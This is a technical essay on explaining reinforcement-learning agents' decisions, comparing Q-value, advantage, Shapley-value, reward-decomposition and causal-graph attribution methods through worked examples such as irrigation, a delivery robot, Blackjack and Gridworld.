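Pests eat part of a crop, so they lower the value of every amount of water that an irrigation agent could choose. Like the Friday bonus at the robot's depot, they need not change which choice is best. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022) use this case in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* to warn about explanations based on Q-values. Methods that score features by their effect on the Q-value will give the pests a nonzero score, whether they use gradients, Shapley values or a causal model. That score does not explain why the agent chose a particular amount of water.

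Whether pests change the decision depends on how they damage the crop. Suppose a watered field yields 10, a dry one yields 6, and the water costs 3, so watering is worth 7 and not watering is worth 6. If pests always eat 2 units of crop, the values fall to 5 and 4, and watering is still better by 1. If they eat half of the crop, watering is worth 5 − 3 = 2 and not watering is worth 3, so the best action changes. In the first case the pests are only value-relevant, because they change only the value estimate. In the second they are also decision-relevant, meaning that they change which action the agent chooses or the gaps between the values of its actions. Wang and colleagues' one-sentence example of the pests holds for the first case.

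They also give a numerical example. In a one-step problem, the state has two features $z_1$ and $z_2$, the action $a$ can be anything from −1 to 1, and the reward is $100z_2 + a z_1$. The best action is 1 if $z_1$ is positive and −1 if it is negative, so $z_2$ is irrelevant to the choice. At $z_1 = 0.5$ and $z_2 = 0.2$, the best action is worth 20.5. Adding 0.1 to $z_2$ raises this by 10, while adding 0.1 to $z_1$ raises it by 0.1. A score based on the Q-value is therefore a hundred times higher for the irrelevant feature.

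Wang and colleagues recommend scoring features by how much the action changes, with Q-value scores as a supplement. But the action-based score can miss a feature that matters to the decision. Moving $z_1$ from 0.5 to 0.6 doesn't change the action either, so both features score zero. The same thing happened in their Blackjack experiment, where the player's hand scored zero at most steps because one point more or less rarely changed whether the agent drew a card. They found the Q-value scores more reasonable there. Q-value scores may not isolate what matters to the decision, though, because a better hand also raises the chance of winning whatever the player does next. The difference between the Q-values of two actions avoids both problems. In the one-step example, $Q(s,1) - Q(s,-1) = 2z_1$, which changes whenever $z_1$ does and doesn't depend on $z_2$.

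### Adding the same amount to every action

The pest example illustrates a general pattern. Every Q-value is the sum of a state value and an advantage, $Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)$, and only the advantage differs between actions in a given state. Shapley values are linear, so a feature's score for $Q$ is its score for $V$ plus its score for $A$. An old result about reward design shows that the score for $V$ has little to do with which action is chosen.

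Engineers often add extra rewards to speed up training, such as a small bonus for getting closer to a goal. This is reward shaping, and done carelessly it changes which policy is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, credit Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) with a form that never does. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, its potential, and replace the reward with

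$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along any path $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the extra rewards, discounted and added up, are

$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) + \gamma^2\big(\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big) + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

What the agent gains on entering a state, it loses on leaving it, and only the potential of the starting state remains. That amount is the same for every action and every policy, so

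$$Q'_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s), \qquad V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s), \qquad A'_\pi(s,a) = A_\pi(s,a).$$

If two actions are worth 5 and 3 and the state has a potential of 4, the shaped values are 1 and −1, so the gap is still 2. MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) derives the same result from the Bellman equation and adds, as a check, that all policies are equally good if the shaping is the only reward.

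The cancellation fails if an episode ends in a state with a nonzero potential, because no later step subtracts the bonus. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the potential must therefore be zero in terminal states. When the delivery robot's battery is nearly flat, at 2 units of charge, going out ends the episode and is worth 4, while recharging first is worth 8. If the end state has a potential of 50 and every other state has a potential of zero, going out at once earns an extra $0.9 \times 50 = 45$ and is worth 49. Recharging first delays the bonus by a step and is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 55 = 48.5$, so going out at once becomes the better choice.

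$\Phi$ must be zero at the end state but can otherwise be chosen freely, so the attributions can be too. A feature's Shapley value for the shaped estimate is its old Shapley value minus its Shapley value for $\Phi$. A potential that falls as the robot's lamp gets brighter can therefore give the lamp a large positive score. Setting $\Phi$ equal to the optimal state value $V^*$ removes every score, because the shaped optimal value is then zero in every state. The best actions don't change in either case. SARFA's scores don't change either, since they depend only on differences between Q-values.

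Engineers shape rewards in practice, so an attribution of a trained value network may largely reflect their choice of $\Phi$. Nobody can recover that choice by watching the agent. Skalse and colleagues prove that an observer with unlimited data on an agent that picks its actions by a softmax over optimal advantages can't distinguish a reward function from a shaped version of it. The Q-function does distinguish them, so the level of a Q-value contains information that the behaviour doesn't.

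All this applies to exact values, which a network in training doesn't have. Müller and Kudenko trained agents on a 25-by-25 grid with $\Phi = V^*$, in theory the best possible guidance. Agents whose Q-values all started at zero soon found short routes, but those that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it can determine whether the agent finds that policy in the time available.

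### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

If an attribution of the value estimate doesn't explain the choice, another attribution should. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) observed that earlier researchers had applied the SHAP package to policies or value functions without working out what the scores meant for an agent. Their framework, SVERL, now separates three targets, each with its own $v(S)$, where $S$ is again the set of available features. Here, $x$ is the present state and $X$ is a state drawn from those the agent visits.

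- **Behaviour** is the probability of an action. With some features missing, it is the average probability over the states that match the available ones, $\pi_S(a) = \mathbb{E}[\pi(a \mid X) \mid X_S = x_S]$.
- **Outcome** is the return the agent really gets. Here $v(S)$ is the expected return if the agent chooses with the probabilities $\pi_S$ whenever it is in state $x$, and follows its normal policy with full information everywhere else.
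- **Prediction** is the value estimate itself, $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[\hat V(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. This is the conditional version from the previous section, and the policy stays as it is.

The 2023 paper's smallest example, Gridworld-A, has four squares in two rows. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 10, there is no discounting, and North is the best action in every square. North is worth 8 from either square in the lower row ($y = 1$) and 9 from either square in the upper row ($y = 2$). For the lower-left square, the predicted value of North with no features known is the average of 8, 8, 9 and 9, which is 8.5. Knowing $y$ alone lowers the prediction to 8. Knowing $x$ alone leaves one square from each row, so the prediction stays at 8.5 until $y$ is added and lowers it to 8. Because $y$ contributes −0.5 in both orders, its Shapley value is −0.5, and that of $x$ is zero.

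Yet the agent would go North without knowing $y$, and would get the same return. For behaviour and for outcome, both coordinates score zero.

Shaping can reverse the sign of the −0.5. If the upper row has a potential of 2 and everything else has a potential of zero, north is worth 8 from the lower row and 7 from the upper. The average is then 7.5, and $y$ gets +0.5 in the same square, although the agent makes the same moves.

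The opposite problem occurs in tic-tac-toe. The agent and its opponent both play perfectly, so every game is a draw and every state the agent reaches is worth zero. In one position, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block or lose. In the explanation of the predicted value, all nine squares score zero because the estimate is constant. The opponent's two marks score highest in the explanation of the outcome, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. Blocking leads to a draw, worth 0, and any other move leads to a loss, worth −1, but the state value doesn't reflect this difference.

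Beechey and colleagues' example of the vehicle that follows road signs illustrates all three targets. The vehicle comes to two junctions. At the first, the sign points right and reads 10 miles. At the second, it points left and reads 2 miles. Each move gives a reward of −1, and arriving gives a reward of 10. Both turns at the first junction are equally good, but a wrong turn at the second takes the vehicle off the map.

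| Junction | Target | Neither feature known | Both known | Score for arrow | Score for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (right, 10 miles) | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First | Return obtained | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Predicted return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second (left, 2 miles) | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second | Return obtained | 4 | 9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
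| Second | Predicted return | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

At the second junction the sign adds 5 points to the return, because a vehicle that guessed would average 4, getting 9 half the time and −1 the other half. Distance and the arrow share the credit equally only because these are conditional values and each feature can be inferred from the other. If we instead assume that the vehicle ignores distance and guesses when it can't see the arrow, the arrow gets all the credit for behaviour and all 5 points at the second junction.

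Gridworld-A is unusual in having a constant policy, and the tic-tac-toe game in having a constant value, but the explanations of behaviour, outcome and prediction also differ in more typical games. In a two-letter version of Mastermind, the agent guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. This clue gets large positive scores for behaviour (the next guess) and outcome (the return), because it narrows the possible codes to two. It gets a large negative score for the prediction, because the agent would have been in a better position with a clue of zero, which leaves only one possible code. In Minesweeper, the revealed number that locates the second mine gets the highest scores for behaviour and outcome. The prediction scores are positive for opened squares and negative for unopened ones, so they mostly track how far the game has progressed.

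A formula that follows from these definitions connects outcomes with advantages. If the agent doesn't return to state $x$ later in the episode, then

$$v_{\text{outcome}}(S) = V(x) + \sum_a \pi_S(a)\,A(x,a).$$

An outcome score is thus a change in behaviour, weighted by what each action gains or loses. At the second junction, a wrong turn has an advantage of −10, and a vehicle that guesses turns the wrong way half the time, which gives 9 − 5 = 4, as in the table. Adding a potential changes $V(x)$ by the same amount for every $S$, so that amount cancels when we subtract one $v$ from another. Shaping therefore changes prediction scores but not behaviour or outcome scores.

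A Q-learning agent chooses actions using the differences between their Q-values, so Shapley values for those differences are related to its behaviour. Beechey and colleagues conclude that Shapley values for a value function have no relation to an agent's performance or behaviour, which is right for a single value such as $V(s)$ or $Q(s, \text{North})$ but too strong for differences between Q-values.

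In a taxi game, the destination gets a negative outcome score while the passenger is still waiting at the kerb, because an agent that can see the destination but not the passenger is more likely to drive to the destination too early. The score measures how much the information helps or harms this particular policy when other information is missing, although the real agent always has all the information.

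### Dividing the reward into parts

Another way to explain a choice is to divide the reward, instead of the state, into parts. In 2019, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, noted that many reward functions are already sums of meaningful terms, which the agent receives as a single number. They keep the terms separate and learn one Q-value for each, so that

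$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a).$$

After a move to state $s'$, the learning algorithm finds the action $a^+$ with the highest total value there. It then moves every component towards $r_c + \gamma Q_c(s', a^+)$. All the components therefore estimate rewards for the same future, in which the agent follows its overall policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that each component converges to its correct value when the values are stored in a table.

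An older method, the hybrid reward architecture, estimates each component's value as if the agent's next action will be the best one for that component alone, which can lead to absurd behaviour. In a grid world called Cliffworld, an agent trained this way stood directly below a treasure and walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its "treasure" value was estimated as if it would fetch the treasure next, and its "gold" value as if it would go for the gold bars. Walking into the wall left both rewards available, while taking the treasure would have ended the episode.

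To explain why the agent prefers action $a_1$ to $a_2$, subtract component by component: $\Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$. Suppose the delivery robot prefers a long route to a short one for these (invented) reasons:

| Part of the reward | Long route | Short route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcels | 12 | 7 | +5 |
| Collisions | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Tips | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| Battery wear | −8 | −2 | −6 |
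| Lateness | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | +2 |

A reader can follow five reasons, but the reward for OpenAI's Dota 2 agent had more than ten parts. To keep explanations short, Juozapaitis and colleagues define a minimal sufficient explanation, which includes only the reasons needed to show why the agent values one action above another.

1. Add up the disadvantages of the preferred action. Here they come to 6 + 1 = 7.
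2. Take positive reasons, largest first, until they outweigh that total. Parcels alone give 5, which is too little. Parcels and collisions give 8, so these two are the positive part.
3. Remove the smallest reason in that set. This leaves 5, the advantage that just fails to be enough.
4. Find the fewest negative reasons that add up to more than 5. Battery wear is enough on its own, with 6.

The explanation is that the long route does better on parcels and collisions, and that it needs both advantages to outweigh its battery wear. The explanation leaves out tips and lateness.

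Subtraction also removes anything that all actions share. If part of the reward is potential-based shaping, its component is $-\Phi(s)$ for every action, so the difference between any two actions is zero. In one of the 2019 experiments, Juozapaitis and colleagues used Lunar Lander, where an agent fires engines to land a spacecraft, and compared firing the main engine with doing nothing near the landing pad. The minimal explanation consisted of shaping rewards for speed and for distance to the pad, and the rewards for landing or crashing hardly influenced the decision. They took this as a warning to engineers who care about the landing. It also implies that either the shaping was not potential-based or the component estimates were wrong, because with potential-based shaping and exact values, the shaping differences would have been zero.

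Reward decomposition doesn't show how the decision depends on the state. Suppose the robot has $C$ units of charge and must choose between recharging first and going out now. The parcels component favours recharging by $9 - 2C$, and the charging fee counts against it by 1. At 2 units the two differences are +5 and −1. From these, a user can see that the robot recharges for the sake of more parcels, but not that the first difference depends on the battery reading, that it falls by 2 with each extra unit of charge, or that the preference reverses above 4 units. To find that out, one must attribute each difference to state features, with all the choices that this involves. Some later methods learn a mask over the state for each part of the reward. Reward decomposition also requires a reward that comes in named parts, and a win or a loss at chess has no such parts.

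### When the level of the value is what matters

Explaining only advantages, and never values, fails when an agent acts optimally. The best action's advantage over the optimal policy is zero in every state, because the policy's average is the value of that action. Every feature would therefore score zero for the action the agent took. Advantages are informative only for actions the agent rejected, so the user has to name an alternative, and different alternatives can give different explanations.

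A feature can change the gap between the values of two named actions without changing which one the agent chooses. If an agent in Gridworld-A stays where it is when it walks into the edge, then from the lower row South is worth 7 and North 8, a gap of 1. From the upper row, South is worth 7 and North 9, a gap of 2. The $y$ coordinate gets an attribution of −0.5 for this gap in the lower row, although North is best in both rows. The coordinate affects how much return a mistake would lose, which an engineer may well want to know, but not what the agent does. Multiplying every reward by ten would likewise multiply the gaps by ten without changing a greedy agent's choices.

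People need the level of the value when they compare the agent's prospects with an option that the agent doesn't have. Suppose a courier firm offers to take over the robot's round, leaving the robot's owner a net profit of 9. At 2 units of charge, the robot's best action is worth 8, so the owner should accept. The gap of 4 between recharging and going out doesn't help with this choice. For the same reason, a farmer wants to know that pests have cut the expected harvest even if the irrigation schedule stays the same. Both users need the value in the original reward. If the engineers used shaping, someone has to add $\Phi(s)$ back to the learned value before explaining it.

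Levels also expose errors that differences can hide. Juozapaitis and colleagues inspected the components of the hybrid architecture in Lunar Lander and found large positive values for parts of the reward that could only be negative, such as the penalty for speed. They traced the problem to the optimiser, which produced small positive values early in training. The error then grew because the network used its own estimates as targets. A positive value for a penalty is plainly wrong, but subtracting one action's value from another's cancels any error that is equal for all actions.

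And a level in one state is part of a gap in the state before it. With a deterministic next state $s'_a$, the value of an action is

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma V(s'_a),$$

so whatever raises or lowers the next state's value matters now, if the present action can influence it. Suppose wet soil attracts pests and their arrival would lower tomorrow's value by 2. Tomorrow they will be irrelevant to how much the agent waters. Today they reduce the value of watering by 1.8, at $\gamma = 0.9$, and may be the reason to keep the tap closed. An explanation that discards tomorrow's level as irrelevant to tomorrow's choice also discards the reason for today's.

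Whether a feature matters to a decision also depends on which actions are available. Giving the irrigation agent a sprayer makes the pests relevant to its next choice, even though they eat as much as before.

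## Scoring features on a known causal graph

Wang and colleagues score a feature by making a single change to it, rather than averaging over many feature orderings as causal Shapley values do. They shift the feature in a causal model, let the shift affect the other features, and measure how much the agent's action or Q-value changes. The method takes the causal graph as given. They published it in 2022, with a journal version in 2023.

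### From the graph to a score

The method needs a trained policy, its Q-function, a log of the agent's runs, and the graph. Arrows in the graph run between features of the same moment (humidity affects crop weight), from every state feature to the action, and from one time step to the next. The user supplies the arrows but not the equations. Explaining one decision then takes five steps:

1. Fit an equation for each variable. The method assumes that a variable is some function of its direct causes plus noise, $V_i = f_i(\text{Pa}_i) + U_i$, and learns $f_i$ from the log by regression or with a small neural network. The action gets an equation too.
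2. Recover the noise in the case at hand, by subtracting each fitted prediction from the value that actually occurred.
3. Add a small amount $\delta$ to one feature, ignoring that feature's own equation.
4. Recompute everything downstream of it with the same noise, ending with the action.
5. Divide the change by $\delta$.

Let $s$ and $a$ be the actual state and action, and $s'$ and $a'$ the state and action after the shift and all its effects. The action-based and Q-based scores of feature $i$ are

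$$w^{(i)} = \frac{|a' - a|}{\delta}, \qquad {}^{Q}w^{(i)} = \frac{|Q_\pi(s',a') - Q_\pi(s,a)|}{\delta}.$$

In the experiments, Wang and colleagues average the scores for $+\delta$ and $-\delta$. Steps 2 to 4 are Pearl's three-step procedure for counterfactuals, so the scores apply to this particular state rather than the average state.

Their toy model, without its third feature, has the equations

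$$s_2 = c_{12}s_1 + u_2, \qquad A = c_1 s_1 + c_2 s_2^2.$$

Let $c_1 = 1$, $c_2 = 0.5$, $c_{12} = 2$, $s_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 1$. Then $s_2 = 3$ and the action is $1 + 0.5 \times 9 = 5.5$. Increasing $s_1$ by $\delta = 0.1$ to 1.1 raises $s_2$ to 3.2 and the action to $1.1 + 0.5 \times 10.24 = 6.22$. The score of $s_1$ is therefore $0.72/0.1 = 7.2$. A saliency method changes the $s_1$ input but leaves $s_2$ at 3, so the action becomes 5.6 and the score is 1.

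The saliency score is the direct effect of $s_1$ on the action, which is 1. The causal score is the total effect, 7.2, which adds the 6.2 that passes through $s_2$. Wang and colleagues' saliency formula conditions on every input, so it measures the effect of overwriting one of them, as a gradient does. That is also a causal effect, although they describe the gap between the scores as one between causation and association. Somebody who suspects that the $s_1$ sensor is faulty needs the direct effect, but predicting the result of changing $s_1$ in the world requires the total effect.

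Recovering the noise also matters because the effect of $s_1$ depends on $u_2$. Raising $s_1$ by the same amount on a new occasion, with $u_2$ averaging zero, would change the expected action by 5.2 per unit. In this case $u_2$ is 1, which puts $s_2$ on a steeper part of its curve.

Unlike Shapley values, these scores do not divide a total among the features. The score of $s_2$ is 3.05 under either method because $s_2$ affects the action only directly. The causal score of $s_1$ also includes the influence of $s_2$, which is therefore counted twice. A score of zero also does not show that the policy ignores a feature. If $c_1$ were −6.2, the two paths from $s_1$ to the action would cancel at this step size and the causal score of $s_1$ would be 0, even though the policy would respond strongly to $s_1$ as an input.

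### Irrigation, braking and Blackjack

The 2022 experiments used small simulations. In the irrigation problem, a policy sets the amount of water $I$ from the humidity $H$, the crop weight $C$ and the solar radiation $D$:

$$I = \frac{(D^2 - 0.4H)(1.6C + 0.2)}{0.6}.$$

The policy does not receive the precipitation $P$, but precipitation determines most of the humidity, since $H = 0.3H_{\text{prev}} + 0.7P$. On the day that Wang and colleagues explain, $P = 0.07$, $H = 0.12$, $C = 0.44$ and $D = 0.70$, and the policy sets $I = 0.67$. They report two advantages over a saliency map: their method gives precipitation a score, and it gives humidity and radiation higher scores because both also affect the crop's growth.

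The first advantage is real, because a method that only alters the policy's inputs cannot find the effect of precipitation on watering. By the formula above, a one-unit increase in humidity changes the watering by −0.60, so a one-unit increase in precipitation changes it by $0.7 \times -0.60 = -0.42$.

The second is doubtful for humidity. In the simulation's growth equation, humidity affects crop weight only through a squared term with a coefficient of 0.07. For any previous watering between 0 and 1, the path through crop weight adds between −0.01 and +0.03 to the direct effect of −0.60. A positive contribution would lower the score. Any larger gap must come from errors in the fitted equations, which Wang and colleagues learned with a network of three layers of four units each.

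In the collision-avoidance problem, a car must reach the end of a road as fast as possible and stop there. The state consists of its speed $V_t$, the distance from the start $X_t$ and the distance to the end $D_t$. The best policy accelerates fully until $D_t$ falls to $v_{\max}^2/(2e_{\max})$, where $v_{\max}$ is the top speed and $e_{\max}$ the maximum acceleration, and then brakes fully. (The paper's text describes this policy, but its formula has the inequality reversed.) The policy depends only on $D_t$, so a saliency map gives $X_t$ a score of zero throughout. When the features are scored on the causal graph, where $X_t$ determines $D_t$, both distances peak at 0.502 between steps 303 and 322, around the switch to braking. The speed scores zero at every step.

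Blackjack shows why the Q-based score is needed. The state is the player's total, whether the player has a usable ace (one that can count as 11), and the dealer's visible card. As described in the previous section, the player's total had an action-based score of zero at most steps. A zero can mean either that no path leads from the feature to the action, or that a path exists but a one-point change is too small to alter the choice. The Q-value can change even when the choice does not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drawing a card is worth −0.40 and stopping −0.50, and that one more point lowers the value of drawing to −0.45. The agent still draws, so the action-based score is 0, but the Q-based score is 0.05.

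In the game that Wang and colleagues analysed, the Q-based scores were generally highest at the first step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the state being close to the boundary between drawing and stopping. That would explain a high action-based score but not a high Q-based one, because the two actions are worth about the same at the boundary and switching between them hardly changes the Q-value. The Q-based score also has the weakness seen in the pest example: it can be large for a feature that affects all actions equally.

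Lunar Lander, which has eight state features, gives some idea of how much the graph adds in a less contrived problem. The causal scores were close to the saliency scores throughout the landing and differed only for the position and the angle. Only these two features have a second path to the action, through the legs' contact with the ground, so for every other feature the total effect equals the direct effect.

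### Scores for past states and actions

The method can also score the past. It chains together copies of the graph, one for each time step, and assumes that the equations stay the same over time. Somebody can then shift feature $i$ at an earlier step $\tau$ and follow the effects forward to the action at step $t$:

$$w_t^{(i),\tau} = \frac{|a'_t - a_t|}{\delta}, \qquad \text{where } a'_t \text{ follows from setting } S_\tau^{(i)} = s_\tau^{(i)} + \delta.$$

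The same method scores past actions. A saliency map of the present input cannot score them for a policy that receives only the present state, because the past affects the current action only through its effect on that state. In the irrigation problem, today's humidity includes 0.3 times yesterday's, so a one-unit increase in yesterday's humidity changes today's watering by $0.3 \times -0.60 = -0.18$ along that path.

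In the car problem, the scores of the previous position $X_{t-1}$ followed the same curve as those of $X_t$, shifted by one step. In Blackjack, Wang and colleagues used Q-values to score everything that led up to the action at step 4. The player's earlier totals had roughly equal scores, since an extra point usually stays in the hand no matter when it is added. Past actions scored higher the closer they were to step 4. These patterns are plausible, but they follow largely from the rules of the game, which the graph already contains.

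### Whether position causes distance

The car result depends on the arrow from $X_t$ to $D_t$. This arrow is odd because the distance to the end is by definition the length of the road minus the distance travelled. Wang and colleagues justify it by saying that the path length causes the *measurement* of the distance to the end. This works if $D_t$ is a sensor reading, because moving the car changes the reading but tampering with the sensor does not move the car. But if $D_t$ is the distance itself and the road has a fixed length, neither $X_t$ nor $D_t$ can change without the other, so the arrow could equally well point from $D_t$ to $X_t$. The score of $X_t$ would then be zero, as in the saliency map, and the score of $D_t$ would stay the same.

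A more formal objection is that, in a Markov decision process, features at the same time step do not affect each other. In the journal version, Wang and colleagues accept that this is true by definition, but reply that anyone who changes one feature by hand must still respect real-world causality, or the result may be an impossible state. Their own method only partly avoids impossible states. Shifting $X_t$ also changes $D_t$, but shifting $D_t$ leaves $X_t$ unchanged, so a car on a 100-metre road might end up 40 metres from the start and 70 metres from the end. Similarly, leg contact in Lunar Lander is binary, but the fitted equations are linear, so changing the angle can produce a fractional contact value.

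### Wrong graphs, wrong noise and unequal steps

The toy model shows how sensitive the scores are to the graph and to $\delta$. Suppose that $s_1$ and $u_2$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. If someone mistakenly draws the arrow from $s_2$ to $s_1$, regression gives $s_1 = 0.4s_2$ plus noise, which fits the data exactly as well as the true equation.

| Calculation | Score of $s_1$ | Score of $s_2$ |
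|---|---|---|
| Correct graph, $\delta = 0.1$ | 7.2 | 3.05 |
| Arrow between $s_1$ and $s_2$ missing | 1 | 3.05 |
| Arrow reversed | 1 | 3.45 |
| Correct graph, $\delta = 1$ | 9 | 3.5 |

$s_2$ appears more important than $s_1$ when the arrow is reversed. Wang and colleagues reply that the graph can come from background knowledge or from algorithms that infer it from data, though data may not be enough to determine it. They acknowledge that an imperfect model biases the scores, and suggest that the explainer report its confidence next to each score. They were still exploring how to do this, and their experiments do not test a deliberately wrong graph.

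The assumption of additive noise can fail even when the graph is right. Suppose a Blackjack player holds an ace and a 4, which make 15, and draws a 6 to reach 21. With one more point beforehand, the same 6 would have made 22, so the ace would have counted as 1 and the total would have been 12. An additive model cannot represent this drop because it applies the same average change whichever card is drawn. If cards come from an endless deck, an extra point before the draw raises the average total by about 0.23, so even a perfectly fitted additive model predicts about 21. A player would normally stop at 21 and draw at 12, so the model gets the counterfactual decision wrong. As alternatives, Wang and colleagues mention averaging over all noise values that fit the case or learning the noise with a generative network, but they tried neither in their experiments.

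The choice of $\delta$ matters most when the action switches abruptly. The car's action jumps from full acceleration to full braking, so the numerator is either the whole jump or zero. Halving $\delta$ doubles the peak score and halves the stretch of road on which the score is above zero, so the peak of 0.502 depends partly on the chosen step. Wang and colleagues found this pattern in their sensitivity analysis. They recommend a small $\delta$, warn that the action may never change if $\delta$ is too small, and advise against comparing scores from different values of $\delta$. They also suggest dividing all scores by the highest one, which makes runs with different steps easier to compare. This cannot correct for unequal steps within a run, because it divides every feature's score by the same number. Their Blackjack chart has this problem, since it shows the effect of one extra point beside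 the effect of gaining or losing an ace.

### Actual causes of a decision

If the causal model covers only the decision, researchers don't have to decide which features cause which others. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach. In its model of state features, the features determine the state, the state determines the action through a fixed policy, and no feature affects another. The output is a ranked list of causes rather than effect sizes.

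They use a definition of cause by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Suppose a set of variables $X$ has the values $x$ and the agent makes a certain decision. $X = x$ is a weak cause of the decision if there are other values $x'$ for $X$, and values $w$ for a "witness" set $W$ of other variables, that meet two conditions:

- Setting $X$ to $x'$ and $W$ to $w$ changes the decision.
- With $X$ back at $x$, the decision stays as it was, whether all, some or none of the variables in $W$ take their values from $w$.

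An actual cause is a weak cause that contains no smaller weak cause.

Suppose an irrigation agent keeps the tap closed if it is raining or the soil is wet, and today both are true. Changing either feature alone would not open the tap. But if we use the soil as the witness and make it dry, the tap stays closed with rain and opens without it. Rain is therefore an actual cause, and so is wet soil, by the same argument. Changing both features at once opens the tap, so the pair is a weak cause even without a witness. The pair is not an actual cause, because each of its members is an actual cause by itself. Wang and colleagues' action-based score would be zero for both features if the graph had no arrow between them. With an arrow from rain to soil, stopping the rain could dry the soil and open the tap, and only rain would get a nonzero score.

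The responsibility of a cause is $\rho = 1/(1 + |W|)$, where $|W|$ is the number of variables in the witness set, so rain and soil each get 1/2. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025), the full version of the work, turns this into an average with an algorithm called MeanRESP. The algorithm tries the possible settings of the witnesses and the alternative values of the cause, and counts how often the decision changes. In the example, changing rain changes the decision under one of the soil's two settings, and one of rain's two values is an alternative. Rain's score is the product of these two fractions and its responsibility, $1/2 \times 1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/8$. A low score can therefore mean either that the cause needs many witnesses or that few of the alternatives change the decision.

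Nashed and colleagues applied MeanRESP to a robot on a grid that must reach a goal before it breaks down. In one state, the robot was two steps from failure and turned left. The time to failure scored 0.85, the robot's location 0.68, and the type of square it stood on, a normal one, 0.60. The high score for time to failure makes sense, because the robot would have broken down on the direct route to one of the goals. The score for the normal square is harder to interpret. On a fixed map, the location determines the type of square, so the calculation includes an impossible state in which the same location is a repair point. This example supports Wang and colleagues' argument for including arrows between features.

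A second model by Nashed and colleagues traces decisions further back by treating rewards, transition probabilities and state values as variables. Its equations are the Bellman equation and the rule for choosing the best action. Changing a reward therefore changes the values and possibly the policy, so the user can ask which rewards caused a decision. When the robot lost 1 point for a repair, the rewards at two of the goals caused a left turn, with scores of 0.55 and 0.30. When it gained 2 points for a repair, only the reward that had scored 0.55 was still a cause. The robot now planned to stay at a repair location and keep collecting points, so the reward at the other goal no longer mattered. An engineer could notice from this explanation that the reward for repairs was a mistake.

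This model requires explicit rewards and transition probabilities. A planning program has them, but a trained policy network does not contain them in an interpretable form. Explaining a decision by the values of future states is also difficult, because overwriting one value breaks the Bellman equation that ties it to the others. For these explanations, Nashed and colleagues replace the definition of cause with a heuristic. They rank the possible next states $s'$ by $|T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V(s')|/|V(s)|$, where $T$ is the probability of reaching $s'$. This is roughly the share of the current state's value that comes from $s'$.

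In the 2023 study, they also tested whether people like the explanations, by having 189 participants watch clips of a simulated car and rank seven explanations of each manoeuvre. Three came from older heuristic methods, which used state features, rewards or transition probabilities. For each kind of information, participants preferred the causal explanation to the heuristic one. But they preferred the heuristic explanation based on state features to the causal ones based on rewards or transitions, so the kind of information mattered as well as the method. The rankings do not measure whether an explanation is true of the policy, and some participants may simply have preferred fuller explanations. In one of Nashed and colleagues' examples, the heuristic explanation of a lane change gives one reason and the causal explanation gives three.

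The 2025 work also compares actual causes with Shapley values. When MeanRESP samples cases instead of trying them all, it estimates a kind of Shapley value that gives less weight to changes that need many witnesses. Nashed and colleagues ran two versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition and a Shapley method on 60 states from each of four simulated environments. On average, the lists of top causes differed by about 10 to 20%. The two versions sometimes agreed less with each other than with the Shapley method, so the choice between definitions of cause can matter as much as the choice between causes and Shapley values.

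Another way to avoid drawing a graph is to use a model that predicts what happens next. *Causal Explanations for Stochastic Sequential Multi-Agent Decision-Making* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a system that needs no particular causal structure, only a probabilistic model of future states. CEMA samples alternative courses of events from the model and uses them to identify and rank the causes of a decision. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a study with autonomous vehicles in which participants rated CEMA's explanations as highly as good explanations by other participants. The predictive model must still be right about events that did not happen. If it learned from logs in which two features always changed together, it can be as wrong about the effect of changing only one of them as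 a graph with a reversed arrow.

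## Learning the causal factors from raw states

All the methods in the previous section start with named variables, such as humidity or the player's total. An agent that plays an Atari game from the screen has no such variables, and its input may be just a picture of 84 by 84 grey values. No pixel stands for a particular object, because objects move, so a causal arrow from one pixel to the reward would be right only while the relevant object was there. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, therefore try to learn the variables from the picture while the agent is learning to play.

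### Hidden factors behind the picture

Their causal graph has two groups of hidden factors. The factors $\alpha$ cause the agent's action and its reward, while the factors $\beta$ only affect what appears on the screen:

$$S \leftarrow f_S(\alpha, \beta, U_S), \qquad A \leftarrow f_A(\alpha, U_A), \qquad R \leftarrow f_R(\alpha, A, U_R).$$

In the game Gopher, a farmer defends carrots against a gopher. The positions of the farmer and the gopher belong to $\alpha$, and the displayed score belongs to $\beta$. Changing the displayed score would change the picture but not the action or the reward.

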